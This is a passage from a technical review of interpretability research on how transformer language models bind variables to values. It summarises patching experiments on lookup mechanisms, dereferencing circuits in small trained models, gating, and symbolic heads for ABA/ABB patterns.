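Prakash and colleagues tested only examples that the model answered correctly, 80 per experiment, so the results describe successful lookups and are little help in explaining mistakes. They found the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In stories from BigToM, an existing benchmark about beliefs, the steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct looked similar, but the same kind of information occupied different directions in the activations. This is a little surprising because Feng and Steinhardt found transfer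 between tasks. The two teams studied different models and parts of the computation, so their results may not conflict, but a tag that works in one set of prompts may not work in another.

### What happens in the middle of a long list

Most of these stories had only two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used lists of up to 20 pairs and found that order numbers alone no longer explained the answers. They tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two of the ten tasks, and two models did all ten.

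They distinguish three ways to find an answer. Suppose the model reads this list and then has to say what Tim loves:

*Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea.*

- The **positional mechanism** works out that Tim is in the fourth pair and retrieves the drink or food from the fourth pair.
- The **lexical mechanism** uses the word "Tim" itself and retrieves what is paired with it.
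- The **reflexive mechanism** uses a pointer that comes from "tea" and leads back to "tea".

All three give "tea", so ordinary questions can't separate them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore ran the model on another list and asked what Ann loves:

*Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea.*

They copied the activation at the final token from this run into the run on the original list, just before the model would normally retrieve the answer. Now each mechanism predicts something different:

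| Mechanism | What the copied activation specifies | Answer in the original list |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |

If the copied activation had no effect, the answer would still be "tea".

The reflexive mechanism helps with questions such as "Who loves tea?". "Tim" comes before "tea" and can't attend to it, so a lexical search for "tea" can't find "Tim". But "tea" can store a pointer to "Tim". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model can copy this pointer from the first "tea" to the second, then to the final token, and follow it back to "Tim". The mechanism may look circular, but the pointer lets the model look for the answer without already having it.

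The copied activation might already have contained the answer, which would also explain "pie" in the table. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the other list so that Ann loved cod, which the original list didn't mention. Gemma-2-2b did not answer "cod", as expected if the activation contained a pointer with nothing to point to. When they copied the activation one layer later, after retrieval, the model did answer "cod".

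They also blocked attention between particular tokens. When the answer came first in its group, as "Tim" does, blocking the word in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it reduced accuracy to 6%. For a question that could use the lexical mechanism, accuracy was still 90% when the word in the question could not attend to any of the listed entities. These results fit the proposed difference between the mechanisms, because only the reflexive one needs to collect a pointer from the list first.

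In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism largely determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many others came from nearby groups, so the model seemed to locate the group only approximately. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms each pointed to a single group and helped determine the answer. The reflexive mechanism mattered most when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical mechanism mattered most when the answer came last.

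Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives each group i a score:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) · 1(i = l) + w_ref(r) · 1(i = r)

The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to groups p, l and r. N is a bell curve centered on p, and its width σ(p) depends on where p is in the list. The expression 1(i = l) equals 1 for group l and 0 for all others. The weights w come from fitting the formula to the model's behavior. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

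Suppose all three mechanisms favor jam as Joe's item, using invented numbers. The positional mechanism gives ale, jam, pie and tea scores of 1, 2, 1 and 0, which alone give jam a probability of only 0.53. If the lexical mechanism adds 3 to jam's score and the reflexive one adds 1, the probability rises to 0.98. An imprecise positional signal can therefore be harmless when the other mechanisms favor the same item.

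To test the formula, Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared its predictions with Gemma-2-2b's actual probabilities after patching, on groups of three such as a musician, a style and an instrument. A score of 1 means that the two distributions are identical:

| Prediction | Answer first in group | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional mechanism | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
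| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Exact position alone does worse on average than equal probabilities, partly because it puts all the probability on one group. The full formula still scores about 0.85 when an exact position replaces the bell curve. These scores come from experiments that forced the model's mechanisms to disagree, so they shouldn't be read as accuracies on normal questions.

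The blur depended mainly on the number of groups. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists to the length of a 20-group list, the results changed only slightly. But with 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal nearly disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the lexical mechanism weakened. The researchers suggest this may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

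### Which heads do the lookup

Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, looked for heads in LLaMA-13B that fetch the value of a variable in arithmetic problems. They trained a mask to choose which of 1,640 components to patch at the final token. Patching in activations from a problem with a different value for the variable should make the model give that problem's answer. Patching in activations from a problem with a different operation, such as subtraction instead of addition, should leave the answer unchanged.

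The mask selected nine heads, in layers 11 to 19, and one MLP (a layer's block of per-position neurons). On new problems, these components met the first requirement 84% of the time and the second 82%. They did about as well on multiplication, which was not in the training problems. Without the second requirement, the method instead chose ten late MLPs, which probably carried the result of the calculation. Davies and colleagues had only 90 test examples and scored only the first digit of each answer. Their experiment is good evidence that the nine heads carry the value, but it doesn't show how they find it.

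Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, mapped more of the route in Llama-7B, again with seven boxes. Their texts put the object first ("The apple is in Box F") and their questions put the box first ("Box F contains the"), so the model couldn't just continue a repeated phrase. Path patching led to a circuit of 72 heads in four groups:

1. At the first "F", structure-reader heads collect information from the surrounding clause.
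2. At the "F" in the question, position-detector heads pick up this information and represent where the correct object is in the list.
3. At the final token, position-transmitter heads bring in that position.
4. Value-fetcher heads, also at the final token, use the position in their queries, attend to "apple" and copy it.

V-composition links the first three steps, and the last step uses Q-composition. Patching supports the roles of the last three groups. The role of the structure readers is less certain, because Prakash and colleagues named them based only on their attention patterns.

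With all other heads mean-ablated, the circuit answered correctly 66% of the time, the same as the full model. Chance was 14%, and random circuits of the same size scored about zero. The same heads also reproduced 88–97% of the accuracy of three fine-tuned versions of the model. Two of these, trained on arithmetic, reached 82% accuracy on the box task. Copying the outputs of their value fetchers into the original model raised its accuracy to match theirs, so the training seems to have improved a lookup that the model already had.

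Still, these 72 heads may not be the only set that can do the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that an automatic search returned different circuits for copying common and rare tokens, although parts that seemed specific to one group of tokens mostly worked for the others too. Position also doesn't fully describe what the heads use. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that, with seven pairs, accounts based only on position had already predicted patched behavior poorly.

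Choosing heads by their attention patterns alone can pick out the wrong ones. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested three models with about a billion active parameters or fewer on texts such as "Ann lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome. Bob lives in". Pythia 1B gave the right city only 49% of the time, compared with 79% for OLMo 1B and 91% for OLMoE. Pythia's five top-ranked heads attended almost as much to the wrong city as to the right one, and mainly attended to the beginning-of-text token. In the two better models, previous-token heads were most important. This may reflect the prompt more than binding, since the unfinished last sentence repeats earlier wording and an induction circuit could complete it.

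*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) provides more direct evidence about the matching step. Swapping the attention patterns of a group of "dereferencer" heads redirected the lookup to a different pair. The proposed explanation is that the query at the final colon contains a binding ID and the keys at earlier words contain matching ones, much as Feng and Steinhardt had speculated.

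Stories in which objects change hands are harder for this scheme than fixed lists. When Bob trades the map for a lamp, Bob is still the second person but the lamp is the third object. Their order numbers no longer match, so the model has to give the lamp a new tag, link it to Bob in some other way, or work out the trade when asked who has what.

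## Tracing variables through a program: a small transformer learns to dereference

The large models in the previous section had finished training before researchers examined how they bind names to values. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer from scratch on one task, so they could watch the mechanism form. The task was dereferencing, which means following a name to the value it stands for. The model read programs like this one, which is shorter than the real ones:

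```
d=2
e=d
a=5
b=a
f=b
c=b
#c:
```

The last line is a query for the value of c. The program sets c to b, b to a, and a to 5, so the answer is 5. Finding it takes three steps, or hops. The other lines are distractors. The chain of d and e is not connected to c, and f branches off the correct chain at b. A model that picked the first number in the program would answer 2.

The real programs had 16 assignments and a query, with letters as variables, single digits as values and one token per character. Each new line had a 30% chance of assigning a number and otherwise referred to an earlier variable. A chain's chance of being extended was proportional to the cube of its length, so a chain of three assignments was 27 times as likely to grow as a chain of one. This produced long distractor chains too. In early experiments with simpler sampling, models had learned shortcuts, such as giving the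 value of the longest chain. Wu and colleagues also balanced the programs so that the answer was equally often one, two, three or four hops away.

The model resembled GPT-2, with 12 layers of 8 attention heads each, a 512-dimensional residual stream and 37.8 million parameters. Wu and colleagues trained it on 450,000 programs for 15 epochs and kept another 49,000 programs for testing.

### Guessing, a shortcut, and then a method

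Accuracy rose in two jumps:

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | About 12% | Guessed a digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | About 56% | Favored numbers on the first two lines |
| 14,000 to 105,400 | Rose to over 99.9% | Followed the chain |

The shortcut in the second phase worked well because the first line always contains a number (there is no earlier variable to refer to), and long chains often start there. The model got over 90% of programs right when the answer was on line 1, and about 65% when it was on line 2. It was slowest to learn one-hop programs, whose answers can be on any line.

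Five more training runs with different random seeds went through the same three phases. In another run, Wu and colleagues left 10% of the variable-number combinations out of the training data. The model did about as well as before, so it can't have simply memorized pairs such as a=5.

After learning a general method, the model dropped the line-2 rule but kept the line-1 rule, and it used the general method only where the line-1 rule would give the wrong answer. Keeping this shortcut made the model less robust to changes in program length. On programs of 2 to 25 lines, accuracy stayed high when the answer was on line 2 or later. When the answer was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17, because the shortcut had adapted to programs of the usual length.

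Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, offer a reason why binding appears late and suddenly. Training adjusts each attention score in proportion to the attention that position already receives. If a distracting token has a much higher score, the right token gets almost no attention, so the head learns very slowly to attend to it. In a small transformer they trained on synthetic code, attention first settled on symbols such as "=" and ";", and accuracy rose quickly once attention shifted to the variables. This may partly explain the second jump in Wu and colleagues' model, but there the line-1 shortcut never faded, so the general method probably developed in other heads.

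### Following the number through the layers

Wu and colleagues used activation patching to find the route from the number to the answer. For the program above, they would run a version with a=9 and copy the residual stream entering one layer at one position into the original run. If the answer changes from 5 to 9, the copied activation carries information about the number.

They repeated this in every layer at the token after each equals sign in the chain, the variable in the query, and the final colon, where the answer must appear.

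The number took one of two routes. In programs of two or more hops with the answer on line 1, the shortcut moved it straight to the colon in the first layers. In most other programs, it moved along the chain. In our example, it would go from "5" to the "a" in b=a, then to the "b" in c=b, then to the "c" in the query and finally to the colon. The moves between lines happened in about layers 6 to 9, and the number was at the query variable by layer 10.

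Patching single heads showed which ones moved the number. Head 6.5 (head 5 in layer 6) was the most important for the first hop, and 7.7 contributed somewhat. Heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 were mainly responsible for the second and third hops, and heads 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 moved the number to the colon. Head 8.3 was involved in the second and third hops, which suggests the model represents the number in a similar way at each step and can reuse the same head.

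### What "addressable memory" means here

A computer uses a variable's name to find the memory address where its value is stored. Wu and colleagues argue that their model uses the residual stream in a similar way. They trained two classifiers on the stream entering layer 6, at the tokens to the right of the equals signs. The classifier for the number at that token needed only 10 directions in the stream, and the one for the name on the left of the line needed 26. Swapping only the number directions between two programs had the predicted effect 92% of the time, compared with 87% for the name directions.

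At the "5" in a=5, one part of the residual stream holds the name a, which serves as the address, and another part holds the content, 5. A head at the "a" in b=a can match the name and copy the number. *Assign and Add* (2026) found this kind of matching in the weights of another small transformer. That model's first layer copies a variable's name to the position of the number assigned to it, and in its second layer the attention score between two names is highest when they are the same. This resembles the lexical mechanism that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in larger models.

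The comparison with a computer has limits. Wu and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to read the values of all 26 variables from the stream at the end of each line. Even in the best layer, these got only 31% of the assigned variables right and the full table right 9% of the time. They concluded that the model tracks only the relevant bindings. But the query comes last and no position can attend to later ones, so the model has to process the assignments without any information about which bindings will be relevant. It must therefore pass numbers along the distractor chains too. More likely, the classifiers did poorly because each line stores its own binding and no single position holds the whole table.

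### Pointers or copies

A model could pass either pointers or copies of the value along a chain. With pointers, the "b" in c=b would hold only a reference, something like "see a", and the model would fetch the 5 at the end. With copies, the 5 itself would move to that position. The patching experiment provides evidence for copies. The two programs differ only in the number, so a pointer would be the same in both, and swapping it couldn't change the answer. Swaps at later lines did change the answer, so the number must have been there.

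However, the same design can't detect pointers, which the model may also use. In four-hop programs, the effect disappeared after the second line of the chain, yet the model still gave the right answer. Either pointers connected the remaining lines, or the number was spread over several positions, so that replacing one of them wasn't enough.

The tests on longer chains raise the same question. The model never saw more than four hops in training, but it stayed accurate on chains of up to 13 hops when the answer wasn't on the first two lines. In a 13-hop chain, a number that moved one line per layer would need 12 layers to reach the last line and at least one more to reach the colon. The model has only 12 layers, so it must skip lines or use another shortcut. The 13-hop test may also be easier than it looks. If these programs had the usual 16 assignments, only three lines were outside the chain,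 which left few wrong numbers to choose from.

### Gates for writing and reading

Wu and colleagues' examples give each variable only one value, so they don't show what happens when a value changes. Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, using a task from research on human working memory. Each item in a sequence consists of an instruction (Store or Ignore), one of two registers and a symbol. The model must say whether the symbol matches the one the register currently holds. If register 0 holds A, the correct answer to "Ignore, register 0, B" is "different", and the register keeps A. The answer to "Store, register 0, B" is also "different", but B then replaces A.

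Soni and colleagues compare the solution to gating in models of the brain, where one gate controls what enters memory and another controls what comes out. Their transformers had two layers with two heads each and no per-position neurons. In the model they analyzed, the key at each symbol contained the instruction, the register and the symbol. Keys of stored items received 86.8% of the attention in the second layer, and keys of ignored items received 0.4%. The key therefore worked as a gate for writing. The query, which contained the register to look up, worked as a gate for reading.

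Patching supported both roles. When Soni and colleagues changed Store to Ignore in the key alone, attention moved away from the item every time. When they changed the register in the query alone, attention moved to the other register's item. They argue that calling queries and keys separate gates isn't arbitrary, even though the two always act together in attention, because patching each one has a different effect. The write gate doesn't erase anything; the head just doesn't attend to ignored or outdated symbols.

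The gates developed only when the training task needed them. Soni and colleagues made two easier versions of the task. In one, each register had its own set of symbols, so a symbol was enough to identify its register. In the other, ignored items also had their own symbols, so the model could do without the instruction. They then tested all the models on pairings of symbols and registers that were missing from training, mixed with familiar ones:

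| Training task | Write gate | Read gate | Accuracy on new pairings | Accuracy on familiar pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared symbols, 5% held out | Yes | Yes | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Shared symbols, 60% held out | Yes | Yes | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Separate symbols for each register | Yes | No | 77.2% | 94.6% |
| Separate symbols for registers and Ignore | No | No | 88.6% | 80.8% |

The models with both gates clearly generalized best. Oddly, the models in the last row did better on new pairings than on familiar ones, and Soni and colleagues have no explanation for this.

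Even models trained on the full task didn't always learn gates. Of 20 models with different random seeds, five reached perfect accuracy and the others scored between 94% and 99.99%. Many of the imperfect models did badly on the patching tests for gating, with scores as low as 49%. A model can evidently do fairly well with some other strategy, which Soni and colleagues haven't identified. Adding a third register made the task harder to learn, and average accuracy fell to 95.4%. Models first trained on two registers passed 95% within a few epochs, while training first on an easier version helped much less.

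### Large models reading code

A small model trained on a single task can be expected to develop a clean mechanism for it. Large models learn from many kinds of text, and they are surprisingly bad at following long chains when they have to answer immediately. In *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, Jin, Deng and Wang (2026) gave 13 pretrained models programs with three chains, in which the first line of a chain might be K = apple and the next B = K. The models could follow chains of only 1.4 to 3.6 lines with at least 80% accuracy in choosing among the three possible answers. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 83.5% at three lines to 41.5% at five, not far above the 33% expected by chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 292 billion parameters, reached four lines.

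Unlike Wu and colleagues, Jin and colleagues tested for pointers directly. They changed either the word at the start of a chain or one of the references, then restored single activations from the original run to see which ones brought back the original answer. In Qwen3-8B, the word stayed on its own line until about layer 32 of 36, whether the chain had one line or four. The references reached the query earlier, starting with the nearest. To print D, the model would first find that D refers to B, then that B refers to K, and then copy "apple". Prakash and colleagues found the same order in stories, where the model retrieved the drink's number before the drink. Large models seem to rely on pointers, whereas the small model copied the value from line to line. One possible reason is that the small model had only ten values to represent.

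Jin and colleagues then showed that the large models could do much better after a tiny change. They added a LoRA, a small set of trainable weights, at layer 14 of Qwen3-8B and left all the original weights alone. It changes the residual stream h at each position to

s·h + B·A·h

where s is a single number and A and B are narrow matrices, for a total of 65,537 new parameters. With this addition, accuracy on two chains of 24 lines rose from 15.5% to 99%. These were favorable programs, which grouped the assignments by their depth in the chain. When the chains were interleaved at random, accuracy was 76.5%.

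The LoRA acts on each position separately, so the model's original heads must move information between lines. Each line attends to the line that defines its variable, picks up the identity of the chain it belongs to, and makes that identity available to later lines. The value itself is still copied late. Blocking attention to the defining line in layers 14 to 22 reduced accuracy on chains of 6, 8 and 12 lines to chance, while blocking it in later layers had almost no effect. Heads also learned to attend further up the chain, by two lines at layer 16 and seven at layer 22, so the model could resolve 16 lines in fewer than ten layers. A similar mechanism could explain how the small model follows 13-hop chains, but nobody has tested this.

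Experiments on ordinary code are harder to interpret. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the activations of five models to detect a variable's role, such as adding up a total or keeping the best value so far. The classifiers did better than simpler ones based on names or surrounding code. But when an edit removed the variable's role, they still detected that role 68–71% of the time. Pushing activations in the corresponding directions often changed how a generated program used its variables, but usually made the program incorrect.

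Even when a classifier can read the right answer from an activation, the model may not be able to use it yet. *From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo et al., 2026) tested this by copying activations from a run on a short Python program into a prompt without the program, then running the remaining layers. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a classifier could read the answer an average of about 10.7 layers before the model could produce it this way. This is a reason to trust the patching results above more than the classifier results.

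Large models do far better when they can write down intermediate values. *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) found that versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini struggled to answer directly which of two values a variable had after two chains of assignments. The paper treats this task as finding a path through a graph. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did very well on such graph problems, sometimes after more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning. *Debugging code world models* (2026) tested a model trained to predict what code does as it runs. When the model received the correct command at each step and the full state of the variables was written out, it was still 90% accurate after 128 steps. Each step then requires only a short lookup in the latest written state, well within the few lines that these models can follow.

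## Completing ABA and ABB patterns with arbitrary tokens

In the programs of the previous section, every variable had a name. Some patterns have variables that nobody names, and a model has to infer them from examples. In this prompt, each line is one example and the last line is unfinished:

```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

The complete lines follow the rule ABA, in which the third token repeats the first, so the answer is "ks". Under the rule ABB, the third token repeats the second, and the answer would be "ixe". The tokens are random tokens from the model's vocabulary, so nothing the model learned about "ks" or "ixe" in training favors either answer. An ordinary induction head can't select between them, because neither token occurs earlier in the prompt.

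### Why Marcus saw evidence for symbols

In 1999, the psychologist Gary Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of made-up sentences such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li". Then they played sentences made of new words, some with the same pattern ("wo fe wo") and some with a different one ("wo fe fe"). In the first experiment, 15 of 16 infants attended longer to the unfamiliar pattern. The infants had never heard the test words, so they couldn't have relied on which word usually follows which. Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants learn algebraic rules with variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third". A simple recurrent network, a common type of neural network at the time, failed to distinguish the patterns when the words were new.

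That failure depended on how the network represented words. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, agree with Marcus about networks that have a separate input unit for each word. If the unit for "wo" is always off during training, the weights leading out of it never change, so the network learns nothing about "wo". But the problem disappears if each word is a vector of random or pretrained numbers that uses all the units. On test items that shared nothing with the training items, such networks could tell pairs of identical items from pairs of different ones, and a modified recurrent network could produce ABA sequences. A network trained only on simple pairs could also judge whether two pairs showed the same relation.

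Transformers represent tokens with vectors of this kind. The task is also easier for a language model than it was for the infants, because the model has usually seen all the tokens in training and only their combination is new.

### Three kinds of heads

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied the task in Meta's Llama-3-70B (Llama-3.1 70B in the revised version of the paper). With two complete examples in the prompt, the model gave the right answer 95% of the time. Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of heads produce it, one after the other:

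1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, work at the third token of each complete example. The query and keys represent tokens, so the second "iac" matches the first. The value contains the matching token's place in the example and not the token itself. The head therefore writes something like "same as the first" into the residual stream, which amounts to the variable A.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. Their queries and keys represent places within an example. Since a third token is due next, the query matches the third tokens of the earlier examples. The value is the variable stored there, so the head sends A.
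3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, also work at the end of the prompt. The query is now the variable A, which matches the key at "ks". The value is the token, so the head copies "ks".

The idea for the first stage came from the Abstractor, a transformer variant whose heads send information about relations between tokens but not about the tokens themselves. The last stage dereferences the pointer A to get the value "ks".

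Retrieval works only if the model has already linked A to "ks". Yang and colleagues assume, but do not show, that the model adds a representation of A to the residual stream at "ks", much like a binding ID. The link may be simpler than the word "variable" suggests, because A always stands for the first token of an example and B for the second. The model could therefore do the task with two tags meaning "first" and "second".

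An earlier design of the second stage was closer to an ordinary induction head, because it matched on the preceding variable instead of the place in the example. Both designs predict the same similarities between activations for ABA and ABB, so Yang and colleagues compared them on four-token rules such as AABA and ABCB. On those rules, the queries and keys mainly represented the place in the example.

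### Separating the variable from the token

In the original prompt, the variable A and the token "ks" both lead to the same answer. To find out which one a head carries, Yang and colleagues patched activations into this prompt from two others:

| Prompt | Complete examples | Unfinished example | Next variable | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | A | ks |
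| New variable, same token | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | B | ks |
| Same variable, new token | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest | ixe ks | A | ixe |

Suppose an activation from the second prompt replaces the matching one in the original. If it carries the token "ks", the answer should not change. If it carries the variable B, the model should repeat the second token of the original's unfinished example and answer "ixe", which is wrong in both prompts. With the third prompt, an activation that carries the variable should leave the answer unchanged, and one that carries the token should change it to "ixe". Yang and colleagues scored each patch by how much it shifted the difference between the logits of "ixe" and "ks".

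The effects appeared in the layers and positions expected from the three stages. Patching the variable had an effect in early layers at the third token of each example, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. Patching the token had an effect in later layers, also at the end of the prompt. Only a small share of the heads had clear effects, and their attention also fit the account. For example, the symbol abstraction heads attended from the third token to the first in ABA examples and to the second in ABB examples. This pattern was sharper in the prompt's second example than in its first.

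Yang and colleagues ranked the model's 5,120 heads by their score for one kind of head, then removed them from the top down until none were left. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. As a control, they removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, and had to remove almost all the heads in the model to do the same damage. The same was true when they removed heads at random, a control they added in the revised version. So the model needs these heads for the task, but it may need them for many other tasks too.

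The variables aren't completely separate from the tokens. Yang and colleagues compared the heads' outputs across prompts and found that outputs for the same variable were similar. But the outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads were also more alike when the prompts shared a token, so they contain some information about the token. In the revised version, Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on the heads' outputs to distinguish ABA from ABB with one set of tokens, then tested it with a completely different set. It was over 98% accurate for both kinds of heads. Part of each output therefore represents the rule in the same way whatever the tokens are, and the token information may be harmless if later heads use only that part.

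If later heads do read the leaked information, the model's reasoning could depend on the particular words in a problem. Yang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this might explain content effects, in which people and language models reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same.

### Function vectors and ordinary induction heads

Symbolic induction heads are mostly not ordinary induction heads, despite their name. Across all heads, the symbolic induction score had a correlation of only 0.13 with Olsson and colleagues' prefix-matching score, but 0.82 with a function-vector score. In the revised version of the paper, these correlations are 0.11 and 0.86.

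A function vector represents a task that a model has inferred from examples, such as giving the antonym of a word. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes how to find one:

1. Average each head's output over many prompts for the task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that a prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Put one head's average output into the shuffled prompt and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
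4. Repeat this for many tasks, and choose the heads with the largest average effect.
5. For the task of interest, add up the average outputs of the chosen heads. The sum is the function vector.

Adding this vector to the activations in a new prompt can make the model do the task without any examples of it.

Because of the high correlation, Yang and colleagues consider symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads essentially the same. On this view, the function vector for an ABA prompt contains the variable that comes next. But they computed the function-vector scores on ABA and ABB prompts, the same task they used to find the symbolic induction heads. Both scores measure how strongly a head's output at the end of the prompt pushes the model towards one rule, so they should be similar. Computing the function-vector scores on unrelated tasks would be a stricter test. *Which Attention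 Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), for example, averages them over 37 natural-language tasks.

The separation from ordinary induction heads may be clearer in a finished model than during training, since Yang and colleagues cite evidence that function-vector heads often develop out of induction heads. They also measured function vectors at the third token of each example, where function-vector scores had a correlation of 0.47 with symbol abstraction scores and 0.06 with symbolic induction scores. This suggests that the symbol abstraction heads work out the rule for each example and the symbolic induction heads combine the results.

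Yang and colleagues looked for the three stages in 13 models from four families. With ten examples in the prompt, all the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models were nearly perfect at the task and had all three kinds of heads. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and had no clear symbol abstraction heads. The three stages also appeared in letter-string analogies and in analogies based on synonyms or antonyms. But individual heads' scores on the word analogies had low or even negative correlations with their scores on the other tasks. The models seem to use a common strategy across tasks, but with partly different heads.

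### Training models from scratch

Pretrained models can't reveal what made these heads develop, because their training data and architecture are already fixed. Al-Saeedi and Harma, in *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, trained small models on abstract patterns and found that even two layers were enough to learn one. Li and Webb, in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, then varied both the data and the architecture. Most of their models had the same size and structure as GPT-2 small. For the rules ABA and ABB, the input was five tokens, one complete example and two tokens of the next:

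iac ilege iac ks ixe

The answer here is "ks". Each prompt had four new random tokens, and half the prompts followed ABB.

The models developed symbol abstraction heads. Patching identified three of them in an early layer, with the same attention patterns as in the large models. To compare many models, Li and Webb used a single number, the flip rate. At the third token, they averaged the residual stream over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens. The difference between the two averages should contain the rule but not the tokens. For a new ABA prompt, they changed the stream z at the third token in every layer:

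z + (average for ABB − average for ABA)

For ABB prompts they did the reverse. The flip rate is the share of new prompts on which the model then gives exactly the answer the other rule requires. In the example above, the answer would have to change from "ks" to "ixe".

The flip rate depended strongly on how varied the training data was:

| What varied | Less diverse data | More diverse data |
|---|---|---|
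| Number of training prompts | Near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 or more |
| Vocabulary | 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 | Close to 100% with 500 or more |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Share of tokens that had only one role | Near 0% when all did | 98% when none did |

These comparisons aren't equally informative. The models trained on few prompts memorized them and failed on new ones, so they had no general method for the flip rate to detect. Going from two rules to ten also lengthened the patterns from three tokens (ABA and ABB) to five (such as ABABA and AABBA), which may account for part of the increase from 5% to 95%.

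The last row is the most informative, because those models did well on ordinary test prompts whatever their flip rate. Li and Webb call this factor role-token bias. At 100% bias, half of the tokens appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B. A model could then infer the rule by recognizing the third token as an A token or a B token, without comparing it to any other token. To detect this shortcut, Li and Webb swapped the roles at test time. Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed this test at 100% bias. Models with larger vocabularies passed at every level of bias, perhaps because learning the role of each of several thousand tokens is harder than learning to compare them.

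The effect of vocabulary size depends on when the flip rate is measured. Li and Webb measured it when a model first reached 95% accuracy. When they kept training the models with 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. They attribute this to a symbolic solution replacing an earlier statistical one. It isn't obvious what the statistical solution was, since without role-token bias no single token reveals the rule. It may have been a lookup table. With 50 tokens there are only 4,900 possible three-token examples (50 × 49 pairs under two rules), so each would appear about 400 times in the 2 million training prompts. With 500 tokens there are 499,000, so each would appear about four times.

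A much smaller model, with two layers and 0.5 million parameters, didn't go through the early phase. With a vocabulary of 50, its flip rate was already 96% when the model first reached 95% accuracy. The standard model's flip rate at that point was 0%, and it took about 6.5 times as long to rise. Li and Webb suggest that the small model lacked the capacity for the statistical solution.

### A rotation instead of a lookup

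Li and Webb found the first of the three stages in the small models, but no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Instead, the residual stream at the final token contained both tokens of the unfinished example in separate parts, and the later layers appeared to rotate these parts depending on the rule.

Suppose "ks" is in the first slot, "ixe" is in the second, and the output depends only on the second slot. The model then answers "ixe" under ABB without any change. Under ABA, a quarter turn moves "ks" into the second slot, so the model answers "ks".

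Some evidence for this comes from classifiers trained on ABA prompts to predict which of two tokens was the right answer. The right answer in these prompts always has role A, so the classifiers could have learned to detect either the role or the answer. Testing them on ABB prompts, where the answer has role B, shows which they learned. They always followed the role in layers 0 to 4 and the answer from layer 7 on. The switch happened in layers 5 and 6, which fits a rotation. This is weaker evidence than the patching that located the symbol abstraction heads.

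Li and Webb suspect that a model needs more rules, and more uncertainty about which rule applies, before it develops the other two kinds of heads. It's also possible that lookup heads have little use in such short prompts. With a single example, there is nothing to combine across examples. The missing token is always one of the last two, so the model only has to choose between two fixed places and doesn't have to search.

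### Binding without attention

A transformer already has some features that could help with symbols. Dot products between queries and keys measure whether two tokens are alike. Separate keys and values make it possible to find one thing and retrieve another. Li and Webb removed such features one at a time, using a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens:

| Model | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 100% |
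| Separate MLP weights for each position | 100% |
| One shared projection for queries, keys and values | 100% |
| Attention scores from a small learned network instead of dot products | About 90% |
| Four-block MLP without attention | 100% |

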